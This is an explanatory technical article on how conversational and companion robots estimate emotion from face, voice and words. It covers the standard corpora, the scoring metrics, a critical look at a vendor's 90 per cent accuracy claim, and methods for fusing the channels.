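# How conversational robots read emotion from face, voice and words, and how accuracy falls in real settings

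## What does a robot do when it recognises an emotion?

Emotion recognition means estimating a person's emotional state from signals that a machine can record. Conversational robots and on-screen agents use the person's facial expression, tone of voice and words. Engineers call each of these a channel, or modality, and call emotion recognition multimodal when a system uses two or more together. The estimate is only a word such as "sad", or a pair of numbers, that software attaches to a few seconds of speech and passes to the part of the program that picks a reply. This work belongs to affective computing, a field that the computer scientist Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s. Companies now sell companion robots for older people, and some advertise that their products notice anxiety or low mood.

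### One spoken turn

Suppose a user tells a robot, "I want to watch television." A microphone records the sentence, and software finds where the speech begins and ends. Automatic speech recognition transcribes the speech, and another program measures its prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses). Meanwhile, a face detector locates and crops the face in each camera image, and another program classifies the expression. A step called fusion combines the evidence from the channels into one estimate of the user's emotion. The dialogue manager, the program that decides what happens next, uses the transcript and the estimate to select a reply, which a speech synthesiser speaks.

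Alonso-Martín, Malfaz and colleagues (2013), in *A Multimodal Emotion Detection System during Human-Robot Interaction*, described a working version of this chain. The components are old, but few descriptions show so clearly where the emotion goes. Their robot stored each user turn as a record. For the television request, the record had eight entries: the text of the sentence, an action (turn on), an object (television), the user's name, position and posture, any part of the robot's body the user had touched, and an emotion ("neutral"). One component estimated the emotion from the voice, another estimated it from the face, and a decision rule reconciled the two. The robot used the transcript only to identify the request, so a user who said "I feel dreadful" in a level voice and with a still face would probably have been recorded as neutral.

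The designers could write dialogue rules that depended on the entry, such as offering a game if the user is happy. They also suggested that the robot could ask the user to confirm the detected emotion, or take the initiative and try to change the user's mood.

In newer products, a large language model often writes the reply, so designers don't need to write rules by hand. They can add the emotion estimate to the model's input, beside the transcript, so that it can influence the wording. But large models are slow, and a long silence after a sad remark is a poor reply. UBTECH (2026), a robot maker in Shenzhen, describes a two-speed design for its humanoid U1 line, in which one system responds within 500 milliseconds and another, with hundreds of billions of parameters, reasons more slowly. Cheng reports in *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* that the company intends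 the two systems to keep conversation moving while tracking changes in the user's emotions over a long relationship.

The most obvious use of the estimated emotion is to choose the robot's words. The robot can also change its tone, for example by slowing its synthesised voice or no longer smiling on its screen. A third use is to alert a relative or carer who is elsewhere. Alonso-Martín and colleagues cite earlier work that monitored the emotional state of patients with dementia to detect depression. A single conversational turn is of little use for this, so the software has to accumulate estimates over days or weeks. Errors are more serious in alerts than in wording, because a false alert can send a relative across town needlessly, while a misjudged phrase may be forgotten by the next sentence.

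### Robots for older people in 2026

Chinese companies make several of the products that advertise emotion recognition. The newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报, 2026), in *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”*, reported in July that the Guangxi region had bought 35 KZ100 robots from the company Fubao, at around 10,000 yuan each, and placed them in welfare homes and community care centres for older people. The KZ100 holds spoken conversations and, according to the newspaper, recognises anxiety and talks the user through it. The appliance company Haier has launched a home companion called Haiwa, which follows people around the house, reminds them to take medicine and alerts the family if it detects a fall. The same alert system could be used to report distress, although detecting a fall does not require emotion recognition.

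In the United States, the best-established product is probably ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) reports that ElliQ is in thousands of homes. UTMB is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks. ElliQ starts conversations, gives medication reminders and suggests activities. Intuition Robotics reports that 95% of programme participants felt less lonely. Even if that figure is accurate, it isn't evidence that ElliQ reads emotions correctly, because regular conversation might reduce loneliness whether or not it does.

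A robot can also do useful care work by asking questions. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting with a 59-year-old man who has dementia. The robot asks him, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no," and he answers. It only needs to recognise two words for this exchange and doesn't have to estimate how he feels.

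### Three ways of writing an emotion down

Designers have to choose what form the estimate takes. The simplest is a category, one word from a short list. The most common list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed six basic emotions (joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust), and developers usually add "neutral". Alonso-Martín and colleagues chose categories because a rule about a happy user is easier to write than a rule about a user whose activation exceeds 50 and whose evaluation exceeds 90. They kept only neutral, happiness, sadness and surprise, noting that success rates fall as the list grows and that their face software had difficulty with fear, disgust and anger. As a result, the system could not label a user as afraid.

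Valence and arousal replace the list of emotion words with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. Contentment and excitement are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal. The scales can express degree and track changes in mood too small to call for a different word. They separate some emotions poorly, such as fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and activated. Some researchers therefore add a third scale, dominance, which runs from weak to strong.

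Appraisal dimensions describe how a person evaluates an event: whether it helps or hinders their goals, whether they expected it, who caused it, and whether they can cope with it. These dimensions help distinguish fear from anger. Both involve something unwelcome, but an angry person typically sees someone to blame and feels some power to act, while a frightened person doubts they can cope. This distinction could help a companion robot choose its reply, since a user who has lost a hearing aid and feels helpless needs a different response from one who is annoyed with a nephew for moving it. However, a camera pointed at a face records very little about the event the person is appraising.

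Whichever form they choose, researchers usually take their labels from observers who watch or listen to a recording, and less often from the speaker. Researchers disagree about whether observers' labels capture what the speaker felt.

### The two standard corpora

In this field, a corpus is a collection of emotion-labelled recordings that researchers use to train or test a system. Two conversation corpora appear throughout the literature.

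Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded the older corpus, *IEMOCAP*, at the University of Southern California with ten actors, seven professionals and three drama students, in five pairs of a man and a woman. Each pair performed scripts from memory and improvised scenes designed to draw out happiness, anger, sadness, frustration or a neutral state. In one scene, an airline has lost a passenger's bag and offers $50 for it. The actors sat about three metres apart with a high-quality directional microphone aimed at each, and one of the two wore 53 small markers on the face so that cameras could track its movements. The corpus contains about twelve hours of recordings, divided into 10,039 turns averaging 4.5 seconds each.

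Three observers judged every turn, watching them in sequence for context, and chose from nine emotion categories or "other". A single category won the vote in 74.6% of turns. Two evaluators also rated most turns from 1 to 5 on valence, activation (another name for arousal) and dominance. In one scene, a woman announces her engagement and her friend says, "What?" One observer chose happiness for the friend's turn, another surprise and the third excitement. Both evaluators rated its valence 4, but one rated its activation 4 and the other 2.

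Most later work uses a smaller version with 7,433 utterances and six classes: happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated. The classes are fairly even in size. The largest has about three times as many utterances as the smallest, according to the survey *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations* (2022). Researchers commonly train a system on the first four recording sessions and test it on the fifth, whose two actors do not appear in the training data, as in *A Transformer-Based Model With Self-Distillation for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023).

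*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) presents a corpus of 1,433 dialogues, containing 13,708 utterances, from the American sitcom *Friends*. The dialogues often have more than two speakers, and each utterance is labelled as neutral or as one of Ekman's six emotions. The corpus is based on EmotionLines, whose annotators had seen only the transcripts. For MELD, three graduate students watched the video clips and labelled every utterance again, and the researchers kept the majority label. Where all three students disagreed, the researchers dropped the utterance and the dialogue containing it. The line "This guy fell asleep!" had been labelled only "non-neutral", but the students, who could see the speaker's face and hear the raised pitch, labelled it as anger.

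Agreement between annotators rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Poria and colleagues credit the added channels. They may well be right, but they also replaced the five crowd workers per utterance with three briefed graduate students, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the video. Agreement was still far from perfect, partly because about 42% of the utterances have fewer than five words, and a "yeah" or an "okay" can go with almost any emotion.

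Researchers have since built other test sets from MELD. *SemEval-2024 Task 3* (2024), a research competition, added labels for what caused each emotion. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025), another survey, describes M3ED, a similar Chinese corpus with 24,449 utterances from 56 television series.

### How researchers score a system

Accuracy is the share of turns that the system labels correctly. Because conversation is mostly neutral, a system can score well by labelling every turn neutral.

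The other scores for categories are based on recall and precision, which researchers calculate for each class. Recall is the share of turns in a class that the system labels correctly, such as the share of sad turns that it labels sad. Precision is the share of the system's labels for a class that are correct, such as the share of turns labelled sad that are sad. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to class size. Unweighted average recall averages the recall of all classes, counting each class equally regardless of size.

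If 80 of 100 turns are neutral and the rest are happy, sad or angry, a program that always answers "neutral" is 80% accurate without detecting any emotion. Its recall is 100% for neutral and zero for the other three classes, so its unweighted average recall is 25%, the same as for any constant answer with four classes. Weighted F1 is a weaker safeguard than its name implies, because it weights each class's F1 by that class's share of the turns. The F1 for neutral is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or 0.89, and the other classes score zero, so the program's weighted F1 is 0.8 × 0.89, or 71%.

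The same calculation works on real data. MELD's test portion has 2,610 utterances, of which 1,256 are neutral and only 50 are fear.

| Always answering "neutral" | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Unweighted average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 turns, 80 neutral, four classes | 80% | 71% | 25% |
| MELD test set, seven classes | 48% | 31% | 14% |

An accuracy score therefore means little without knowing how common each class is in the test data. Yeste and Rivas-Arévalo (2026), in *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, trained simple text classifiers on *Friends* dialogue, and the best reached 51% accuracy. On MELD's own test set, that would be about three points better than always choosing the most common label, but they used a different selection of scenes, so the margin could be larger or smaller. Accuracy also drops little when a system fails on a rare emotion.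 Missing every frightened utterance in MELD lowers accuracy by less than two points, although fear is presumably among the emotions a carer would most want to hear about. The same failure can lower unweighted average recall by 14 points.

Valence and arousal are numbers, and so they need a different measure. The usual one is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). If the predictions have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, the labels have mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, and r is the ordinary correlation between the two, then

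CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

A CCC of 1 means that every prediction equals its label, and 0 means no agreement. Ordinary correlation (r) can be high when predictions rise and fall with the labels but are consistently too high or too low. The CCC penalises this offset by including the squared difference of the means in its denominator. For example, if a system follows every change in valence perfectly but always answers one point too low on a five-point scale, and both standard deviations are 1, then r is 1 but the CCC is 0.67. A system that always gives the midpoint of the scale has a CCC of 0.

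### A claim of 90 per cent

UBTECH says in its launch material that the U1's emotion model recognises more than 20 "fine-grained emotional states" with over 90% accuracy. Economic Information Daily repeated the figure in July 2026, and Cheng attributes it to Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer. UBTECH lists elder care among the robot's intended uses, and prices start at 119,800 yuan.

In its launch release, UBTECH does not list the emotions or describe the test. It does not say whose voices and faces were used, how old those people were, whether they were acting, or who decided the correct answers. It also does not say whether the recordings came from the robot's own camera and microphones, or how many of the turns were neutral. "Accuracy" might be meant strictly or more loosely, for example by counting an answer as right if the correct emotion is among the model's top few guesses.

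As a rough human benchmark, individual observers in Busso and colleagues' study matched the majority label on IEMOCAP 72% of the time, averaged over the categories. That figure overstates their agreement, because each observer's own vote counted towards the majority and the comparison left out turns with no majority label. UBTECH reports a higher score with more than twice as many categories. The claim could still be true, since clear, exaggerated expressions or a test set dominated by one class would make the task much easier. But the score cannot be compared with published results on IEMOCAP or MELD, and a buyer cannot tell from it how well the robot would do in a living room.

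Outsiders had little chance to check before the autumn. On 28 September 2026, UBTECH told the National Business Daily that deliveries had begun, but customer service at its online store said the robot was still on pre-sale (Yang Hui 杨卉, 2026, *仿生机器人交付延期？*). Cong Dachao, who directs home-robot strategy at Haier, is less confident about the technology. He told Economic Information Daily that the main weaknesses of companion robots are memory, reasoning and understanding emotion.

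## What can be read from the face, the voice and the words separately?

A robot's camera, microphone and transcript supply different evidence of emotion and fail in different ways, even if a company quotes one accuracy figure for the whole robot. A camera can record a smile before the user has spoken. A microphone picks up agitation fairly well, but sound alone is weak evidence of whether the feeling is pleasant. The words often make that clear, unless the speaker is hiding a feeling to be polite.

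### From a camera image to an expression

Marín, Marí and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion*, describe a current way of preparing camera images. Their program takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each utterance, detects the faces, identifies the speaker and crops the speaker's face. If it finds no usable face, it outputs a row of zeros, leaving the rest of the system with only sound and text. Marín and colleagues warn that this process may fail when people turn sideways, cover part of the face or talk over each other.

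A program can describe the cropped face by its geometry, using landmarks, which are points on features such as the eyes, nose and lips. Marín and colleagues measure 68 landmarks relative to the nose and scale them by the distance between the eyes, so that leaning towards the camera doesn't register as a change of expression. A program can also estimate action units, the numbered muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile, and action unit 4 lowers the brows, as in a frown.

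Alternatively, a neural network can learn its own description of the face. Marín and colleagues use one that turns each face crop into 768 numbers, none of which corresponds to a named facial feature. Learned features can capture a crease or a shadow that landmarks do not, but they can also encode the person's identity, the lighting and the background.

To compare the descriptions, Marín and colleagues kept the voice and text parts of their system fixed and changed only the face features. On MELD, the *Friends* corpus, weighted F1 barely changed, staying between 75.3% and 75.8%. On IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations, it was 69.5% with learned features alone, 73.2% with 20 action units (named muscle movements) alone, and 73.9% with learned features and landmarks together. They chose their settings and tested them on the same IEMOCAP session, with one random seed, so the smaller gaps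 mean little. Still, the 20 action units did at least as well as the far larger set of learned features.

An expression also unfolds over time, which a single image cannot show. Marín and colleagues therefore record each action unit's average strength over the utterance, how much it varied, and its average change from one frame to the next. They record only the average of the learned features, so a spreading smile and a fading one can produce the same values.

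In *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*, Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues (2023) recorded 157 people aged about 65 and over in Spain, France and Norway as they talked to an on-screen coach that a hidden person controlled. Their face classifier looked at one frame at a time and chose between neutral, happy and pensive. While people were talking, it recognised 74% of neutral frames and 72% of happy ones, but only 58% of pensive ones, which it often confused with neutral. The researchers think this is because a pensive look consists mostly of movement, which a single frame can't show.

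Their measurements of gaze and head movement support this explanation. They used the same webcam video to estimate where each person's eyes and head were pointing over 1.5-second windows. A classifier that used only these measurements recognised 74% of pensive frames, presumably because people look away while they search for an answer. It recognised only 46% of happy frames, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Gaze and head direction can also help a robot judge whether the user is attending to it, which is useful even when the emotion estimate is poor.

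### Why a talking face can pass for an emotional one

People use the same muscles to form words and to show feeling. Picard called the resulting confusion the speaking effect. In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Presence of Speech using Blind Lexical Compensation*, Mariooryad and Busso (2016) note, for example, that the vowel in "say" spreads the lips and can look like a smile, and the vowel in "go" rounds them and can look like surprise.

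*Improving the Accuracy of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Speaking Subjects* (Bursic, Boccignone and colleagues, 2020) compares a photograph of a surprised face with a video frame of an actor saying "talking" with a neutral expression. Software gave both faces similar scores for action units 25 (lips part) and 26 (jaw drop), but only the surprised face scored strongly on action units 1, 2 and 5, which raise the brows and upper eyelids. A classifier that relied on the mouth could easily label the neutral speaker as surprised.

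Ignoring the mouth would remove much of the effect of speech, but it would also discard useful evidence of emotion. In an earlier analysis of IEMOCAP's facial markers, Mariooryad and Busso had found that the words being spoken accounted for most of the movement around the mouth, while emotion was clearest in the middle and upper face. But a study they cite found that people recognise happiness and sadness better from the lower face. Speech also affects the upper face. *Listen to Your Face* (2017) notes that eyebrow movements correlate with the pitch of the voice, and speakers often raise their brows just to stress a word.

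Researchers have also tried averaging facial measurements over about a third of a second to remove the effects of speech, assuming that an emotion lasts longer than a vowel. This also removes brief expressions. Others have used the voice while the user talks and the face only during silences. A conversational robot can still read the face while it is speaking, because the user is silent then.

Mariooryad and Busso tried to separate speech from emotion instead. They trained their model on mouth movements labelled with the speech sound and the emotion, and it learned how emotion alters the mouth movement for each sound. For an unlabelled recording, it estimated both, adjusting each in turn until they fitted the movement as well as possible. Bursic and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on four IEMOCAP emotions from 53.8% to 60.25%. In their own work, they added features from a lip-reading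 network to give the classifier information about how the mouth was forming words. Accuracy rose by up to 12%, with larger gains when the classifier received more consecutive frames. However, they used 24 professional actors who faced the camera in steady light and all spoke the same phrases. A network can learn the mouth movements of a few set phrases much more easily than those of free conversation.

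How much talking reduces accuracy probably depends on the training data. Mariooryad and Busso describe an experiment in which a classifier did worse on speaking faces, and training it on speaking faces recovered only part of the loss. In the virtual coach recordings, Palmero and colleagues found almost no loss when classifiers used the face alone. Classifiers trained and tested on the same condition had an unweighted average recall of 68.0% for speaking faces and 68.5% for silent ones. With gaze and head movement added, the scores were 71.6% and 74.7%, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures. A developer who trains a classifier on still photographs and uses it in a talking companion can expect a larger loss.

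Some facial movements come from neither speech nor emotion. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and the Nonverbal Responses* (2019) describes research on students who listened to a narrative while solving a task. The researchers attributed the students' frowns to mental effort, not frustration. An older person straining to follow a robot's synthetic voice may frown for the same reason. If the robot mistakes the frown for annoyance and apologises, it gives the person more speech to follow.

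### Measuring the voice

A microphone records a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings. Until the late 2010s, most researchers reduced it to hand-designed measurements. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and energy corresponds roughly to loudness. From one vibration to the next, jitter is the small variation in timing and shimmer is the small variation in strength. A voice with a lot of either tends to sound rough or unsteady. Spectral features describe how the energy is spread across low and high frequencies, which changes with mouth shape and vocal tension.

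Software takes these measurements many times a second, then summarises them over the utterance with statistics such as averages and ranges. A standard set called eGeMAPS has 88 of these statistics. An engineer can inspect them and see, for instance, that the software scored an utterance as highly activated because its pitch was high. The statistics contain very little information about which words the person spoke.

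Most newer systems start from a self-supervised speech model, a network that has already learned the patterns of speech from recordings without emotion labels. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes two such models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Their first layers convert the waveform into a list of 512 numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Another 12 or 24 layers, called transformer layers, then adjust each list based on the sounds around it.

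In pre-training, the software hides some of these time steps and trains the network to fill the gaps. wav2vec 2.0 has to pick out the true sound from a set of wrong ones. For HuBERT, a clustering program first sorts similar sounds into groups, and the network has to predict which group the hidden sound belongs to. To do either task well, a network has to learn which sounds are likely to follow which, so it learns a good deal about words. Neither task specifically requires it to learn about emotion. Dutta (2026) argues in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* that this kind of training under-represents emotional cues.

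Adapting the model to emotion takes far less data than pre-training it. Wagner and colleagues started with a version of wav2vec 2.0 already pre-trained on 63,000 hours of English speech. They averaged its output over each recording, added a small network that turns the average into scores for arousal, valence and dominance, and trained the result on 62 hours of podcasts that listeners had rated. They kept the first layers fixed and trained the transformer layers along with the new network. WavLM, a later model of the same family, needs similar additions. *MSF-SER* (2025) describes a system that pools WavLM's output over time and passes it to a few layers that predict the same three scores.

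Both steps usually discard the absolute volume. Wagner and colleagues rescale every waveform to the same overall strength before passing it to the network, and Marín and colleagues do much the same. This makes sense for a robot because the recorded volume depends partly on how far away the user is sitting. But if someone speaks more quietly than usual all day and otherwise sounds the same, the estimate may not change.

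### Arousal from the sound, valence from the words

A user who shouts "He's back!" may be delighted or furious. Joy and anger both tend to make speech louder, faster and higher in pitch, so the voice shows how activated the speaker is much more clearly than whether the feeling is pleasant. The words are just as ambiguous in this example, but most sentences contain more evidence of whether the speaker is pleased.

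Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026), in *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, compared sound and text in everyday speech. They trained small networks to predict listeners' ratings of short Finnish recordings, and tested them on 2,000 clips that five people had each rated. Predictions from sound alone had a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.686 for arousal and 0.213 for valence. Predictions from text alone scored 0.196 for arousal and 0.266 for valence. Sound was far better for arousal and text was slightly better for valence, although neither predicted valence well.

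People show a similar pattern when they have only a transcript. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Cochrane and colleagues in which one group of raters read transcripts of clips from Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons and another group watched the clips. The two groups largely agreed on whether a speech was positive or negative, but their arousal ratings differed so much that the two sets were effectively measuring different things.

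The best model from Wagner and colleagues scored 0.745 for arousal and 0.635 for valence on podcasts without a transcript, which is surprising if sound carries so little valence. When they trained a wav2vec 2.0 network of the same size on the podcasts without pre-training, the arousal score fell only to 0.624, but the valence score fell to 0.123. Pre-training had supplied something the model needed to predict valence but mostly didn't need for arousal.

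That something was largely the words. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, transcribed the podcast recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in an emotionally neutral voice, so any remaining emotion had to be in the wording. On this synthetic speech, the model's score for arousal dropped to 0.041, close to no agreement at all. Its score for valence was still 0.386, even though the transcripts had a word error rate of 35%.

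| Test | Evidence available | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English podcasts, no pre-training | Voice, including spoken words | 0.624 | 0.123 |
| English podcasts, pre-trained model | Voice, including spoken words | 0.745 | 0.635 |
| Synthetic neutral speech, same pre-trained model | Spoken words only | 0.041 | 0.386 |
| Everyday Finnish | Voice | 0.686 | 0.213 |
| Everyday Finnish | Written words | 0.196 | 0.266 |

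The Finnish figures fit this explanation. Lahtinen and colleagues combined the eGeMAPS measurements with a speech model that had no Finnish in its emotion training. They left the model unadapted so that it would respond to the sound and not the language. The arousal score was close to the English one, but the valence score was about a third of the English one. They also had much less training data than the English work, and the corpora differ in other ways, so language may not explain the whole gap. A manufacturer that trains a voice model in one language and sells the robot in another should still check valence first.

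The model acquires this knowledge of wording only if emotion training changes its transformer layers. When Wagner and colleagues froze those layers and trained only the small added network, the valence score fell by 0.235 on the real recordings, while the arousal score fell by only 0.049. On synthetic speech, the frozen model's valence score was almost zero. Adding a transcript to their best model slightly lowered its valence score, presumably because the model had already extracted most of the useful information in the words. Adding a transcript to a model pre-trained on 128 languages raised its valence score by 0.176.

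A voice model that responds to words can still score them wrongly. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues synthesised simple sentences about air travel, such as "That was an excellent flight", and varied the key word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average valence score was 0.692 for positive sentences and 0.395 for negative ones. Negating a positive sentence lowered the score to 0.509, as expected. Negating a negative sentence should have raised the score, but it fell slightly to 0.372, a change that was not statistically significant. Adding "really" or "somewhat" made almost no difference.

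Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat "not" itself as a sign of unpleasantness, because sentences with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence ratings in the podcasts. Older people often use negations when they answer questions about their health. A voice model of this type might score "It doesn't hurt today" and "I'm not too bad" as unpleasant, although both are good news.

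Average scores also hide differences between speakers. Wagner and colleagues looked separately at the 19 people with the most test recordings. Performance was similar for most of them, but every model did badly on at least one. This is a small problem for a call centre with thousands of customers, but a companion robot may have only one user, and it may read that person's emotions far less accurately than the average score suggests.

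### From a transcript to an estimate

A robot reads words from a transcript produced by speech recognition software, so its input is already an interpretation of the speech. Li (2025) points out in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* that this software keeps what a person says but often loses how they say it. A written "yes" is the same whether the speaker sighed it or shouted it. Recognition errors also make the transcript less reliable.

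The simplest way to estimate emotion from a transcript is to look up each word in a list of emotional ratings. A more accurate way is to use a text encoder, a language model that converts each word or word fragment into numbers and adjusts them according to the surrounding words, so that "fine" gets different numbers in "a parking fine" and "I feel fine". Software then averages the numbers across the text and passes the result to a classifier. In the Finnish study, Lahtinen and colleagues obtained a valence CCC of 0.150 from word ratings and 0.263 from a text encoder. A ready-made program that only sorts Finnish text into negative, neutral and positive did best, at 0.315. It also beat the combination of all their text features, perhaps because they had only about 4,000 clips to train on.

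Graterol, Diaz-Amado and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion Detection for Social Robots Based on NLP Transformers*, built a text-based emotion classifier for a museum guide robot that asks visitors about the artworks. Google's transcription service converted the visitor's speech to text, which the system then classified. F1 was 64% when they pooled all the decisions and 50% when they gave each emotion equal weight, which suggests that the classifier was weaker on the rarer emotions. It may also do worse in conversations at home, where people often leave their feelings unstated, than with museum visitors who have just been asked for an opinion.

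Suppose an older woman's daughter has cancelled a Sunday visit. If she tells the robot, "I'm so disappointed, I'd baked her a cake", her words name the feeling and give its cause, which her face and voice could not do. Appraisal dimensions require this kind of information. If she says only "She isn't coming on Sunday", the classifier has to infer that the visit mattered to her. *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) finds that words expressing a feeling predict valence and arousal with smaller errors than words describing events. The difference was statistically significant for valence in two of the three models tested, and for arousal in one.

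She may also say, "I'm fine, she's very busy." A text classifier would probably label this as neutral or mildly positive. What she says may be true, or she may be protecting her daughter, or she may not want to discuss it with a machine. Sarcasm is even harder to read from text, because the words in "Well, isn't that lovely" are positive and only the tone or the situation shows that the speaker means the opposite.

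Earlier turns supply some of the context. Marín and colleagues put the two previous turns, labelled by speaker, before each utterance in the text encoder's input. Including the cake and the cancelled visit could make it possible to detect that "I'm fine" is doubtful. But if she mentioned the cake ten minutes earlier, it would fall outside those two turns and the encoder would not receive it.

Even with context, systems recognise emotion less accurately when it changes suddenly. On MELD, Marín and colleagues' full system, which used all three channels, correctly classified 86% of turns in which the speaker's emotion was unchanged from their previous turn, and 63% of turns in which it had changed. On IEMOCAP the figures were 82% and 56%. Changes may be harder to recognise whatever the method, but they are also the moments when a companion robot most needs to alter its reply.

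### Strengths and failures of each channel

| Channel | Strengths | Blind spots | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Smiles and other visible reactions, even when the user is silent | The cause of an expression; faces turned away or covered; movement, if the software uses single frames | Labelling a mouth open in speech as surprise, or a frown of concentration as annoyance |
| Gaze and head | Thinking and attention | Happiness | Labelling a happy user as neutral |
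| Voice | Arousal | Valence, apart from what the spoken words convey; silent users; some individual speakers | Confusing joy with anger, or scoring "not too bad" as unpleasant |
| Words | Valence, named feelings, and the event behind them | Arousal; tone; anything the user leaves unsaid | Accepting "I'm fine" or a sarcastic "lovely" as literally true |

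## How are the three channels combined?

Suppose the woman whose daughter cancelled a visit says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, and her face shows almost no expression. Her robot runs a separate classifier on each channel, and each classifier divides its confidence among three emotions. The figures in this example are invented.

| Channel | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
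| Voice | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Face | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Each channel points to a different emotion with the same confidence, so a majority vote would end in a three-way tie. The robot could average the probabilities instead. With equal weights, neutral scores (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.40 and wins. A designer who trusts the words more might give them a weight of 0.6 and the other two channels 0.2 each. Happy then scores 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.41 and wins.

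| Weights (words, voice, face) | Happy | Neutral | Sad | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Neutral |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 | Happy |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.43 | Sad |

The woman's words, voice and face are the same in every row. The weights alone determine whether the robot replies cheerfully, changes the subject or asks about her daughter.

The robot could also multiply the three probabilities for each emotion and rescale the results to add up to 1. Neutral then gets 0.69, because its probability is at least 0.30 in every channel, and the answer is much more confident on the same evidence. Multiplication makes sense only if the channels' errors are independent. A voice model that has learned to recognise words breaks that assumption, because the words then count twice.

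### Before or after classification

These averages are a form of late fusion, in which each channel has its own classifier and a final step combines the outputs. Alonso-Martín and colleagues built their 2013 robot this way, with a rule that reconciled the voice and face estimates. Late fusion needs little alignment, since the outputs only have to come from the same speaking turn. Engineers can train each classifier on whatever recordings suit it, replace one without changing the others, and leave out the face when the user turns away.

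Li, Funakoshi and Okumura (2025), in *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations*, note that late fusion tolerates noise in one channel but cannot capture fine interactions between channels. When late fusion uses a weighted average, the result can't exceed the highest probability that any one channel gives. No choice of weights can therefore raise "sad" above 0.60 in the example, although cheerful words in a flat voice may be stronger evidence of sadness than a flat voice alone. A small network trained on the three outputs could learn that pattern, but it couldn't detect that the voice dropped on the word "fine", because the classifiers have already discarded that detail.

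Early fusion joins the channels' features into one list before any classification. Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning*, do this for each token (a word or part of a word). For an utterance with 15 tokens and four video frames, they match tokens to frames in order, with four tokens for each of the first three frames and three for the last. Each token has 768 numbers from the text encoder. They attach 128 numbers for the matching face and 128 for the voice, and a single network processes the resulting sequence.

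A network that receives such lists can learn combinations, such as a pleasant word that coincides with a frown, but only if each word is paired with the right frame. Wang and Beigi divide the tokens evenly among the frames, so if the user says "I'm", pauses for two seconds and then adds "fine", the words and frames no longer match. They also attach the same voice numbers to every token, so the list can't show a voice falling at the end of a sentence. They acknowledge this limitation.

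The corpora also have alignment faults. For one utterance in MELD, the *Friends* corpus, the transcript reads "Yeah!" but the audio contains a whole sentence. Wang and Beigi removed clips with such mismatches and clips in which they could not find the speaker's face. They kept 10,244 utterances, about three-quarters of the corpus.

Early fusion can do harm even when the alignment is good, because it gives the classifier many more numbers to fit but no more examples. *To Fuse or to Drop?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MELD, the weighted F1 fell from 67.00% with text features alone to 64.45% when voice and face features were added.

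Hybrid fusion combines the channels at more than one stage, and most recent systems use some version of it. Marín and colleagues, for example, let each channel's features draw on the other two, give each channel its own classifier, and then combine the three scores. Such a system can learn interactions between channels and still give a channel less weight at the end. Its answers are harder to trace, though, because the "voice" score already contains information from the words and the face.

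### Cross-modal attention

The usual way for one channel to draw on another is cross-modal attention. Each item in the first channel, such as a word, produces a list of numbers called a query. Each item in the second channel, such as a short stretch of sound, produces a key and a value. The network compares the query with every key to decide how much of each value to retrieve. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

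Here Q holds the queries, K the keys and V the values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each query-key pair, which is high when the query and key are similar. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the keys. The softmax function turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the values.

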